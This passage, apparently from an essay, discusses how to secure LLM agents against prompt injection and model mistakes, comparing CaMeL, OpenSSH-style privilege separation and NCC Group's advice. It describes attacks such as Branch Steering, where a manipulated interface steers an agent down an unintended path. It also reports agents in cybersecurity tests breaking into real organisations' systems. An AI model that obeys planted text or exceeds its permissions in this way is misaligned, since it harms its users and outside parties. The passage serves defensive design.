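sshd's monitor follows fixed rules, and when the developers find a mistake in one, they can correct it. A privileged model might misunderstand Alice's request, choose the wrong tool or do more than she asked, even if no attacker is involved. NCC Group points out that models don't behave consistently across different inputs, and that developers can't easily measure in advance how they will respond. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their own cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. Hiding strangers' text from the privileged model does nothing about mistakes that have another cause.

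Designers can respond by not trusting the privileged model with the final decision. In CaMeL, the interpreter makes that decision, so it resembles OpenSSH's monitor more closely than the privileged model does.

NCC Group would also keep some decisions away from the model. If an agent changes account settings, for example, the server should take the user's ID from the login session instead of from the model, so that the model can't change someone else's account by mistake or because of an attack. NCC Group also recommends that users confirm important changes with a button the agent doesn't control.

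These rules can't prevent mistakes that they permit. If Alice allows her agent to email her contacts and it picks the wrong Ben, the message goes out. Sometimes the right action is unclear. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize all "urgent" emails. What counts as urgent depends on the user, so they argue that even a perfect model would have to ask.

### Engineering or principle?

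*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that agents that operate computers can be both strictly secure and useful. Its security guarantee covers which actions the agent may take, but it doesn't rule out Branch Steering, in which an attacker manipulates the interface so that the agent follows an unintended path that its plan allows.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more doubtful, and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They would build agents for narrower jobs and make it impossible for untrusted text the agent has read to trigger a harmful action. David C goes further and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Xiang and colleagues are somewhere in between. They expect that some security decisions will always need a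 model or a person, but think good design can make those decisions few and narrow.

David C is probably right that current models can't enforce a barrier within their own context, but designers can put one outside the model. They can also take away rights that a task doesn't need. Both are engineering problems, although the solutions make agents somewhat less convenient to use. Mistakes by the privileged model are partly an engineering problem too, since ordinary code can limit the damage even if nobody can make the model fully reliable.

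A better model wouldn't remove the other two problems. An agent that has to act on a stranger's text gives the stranger some influence, and nobody can verify a claim without something to compare it with. People have the same problems. Xiang and colleagues note that people often follow online troubleshooting instructions without checking them, and a human assistant could pay a false plumbing invoice.
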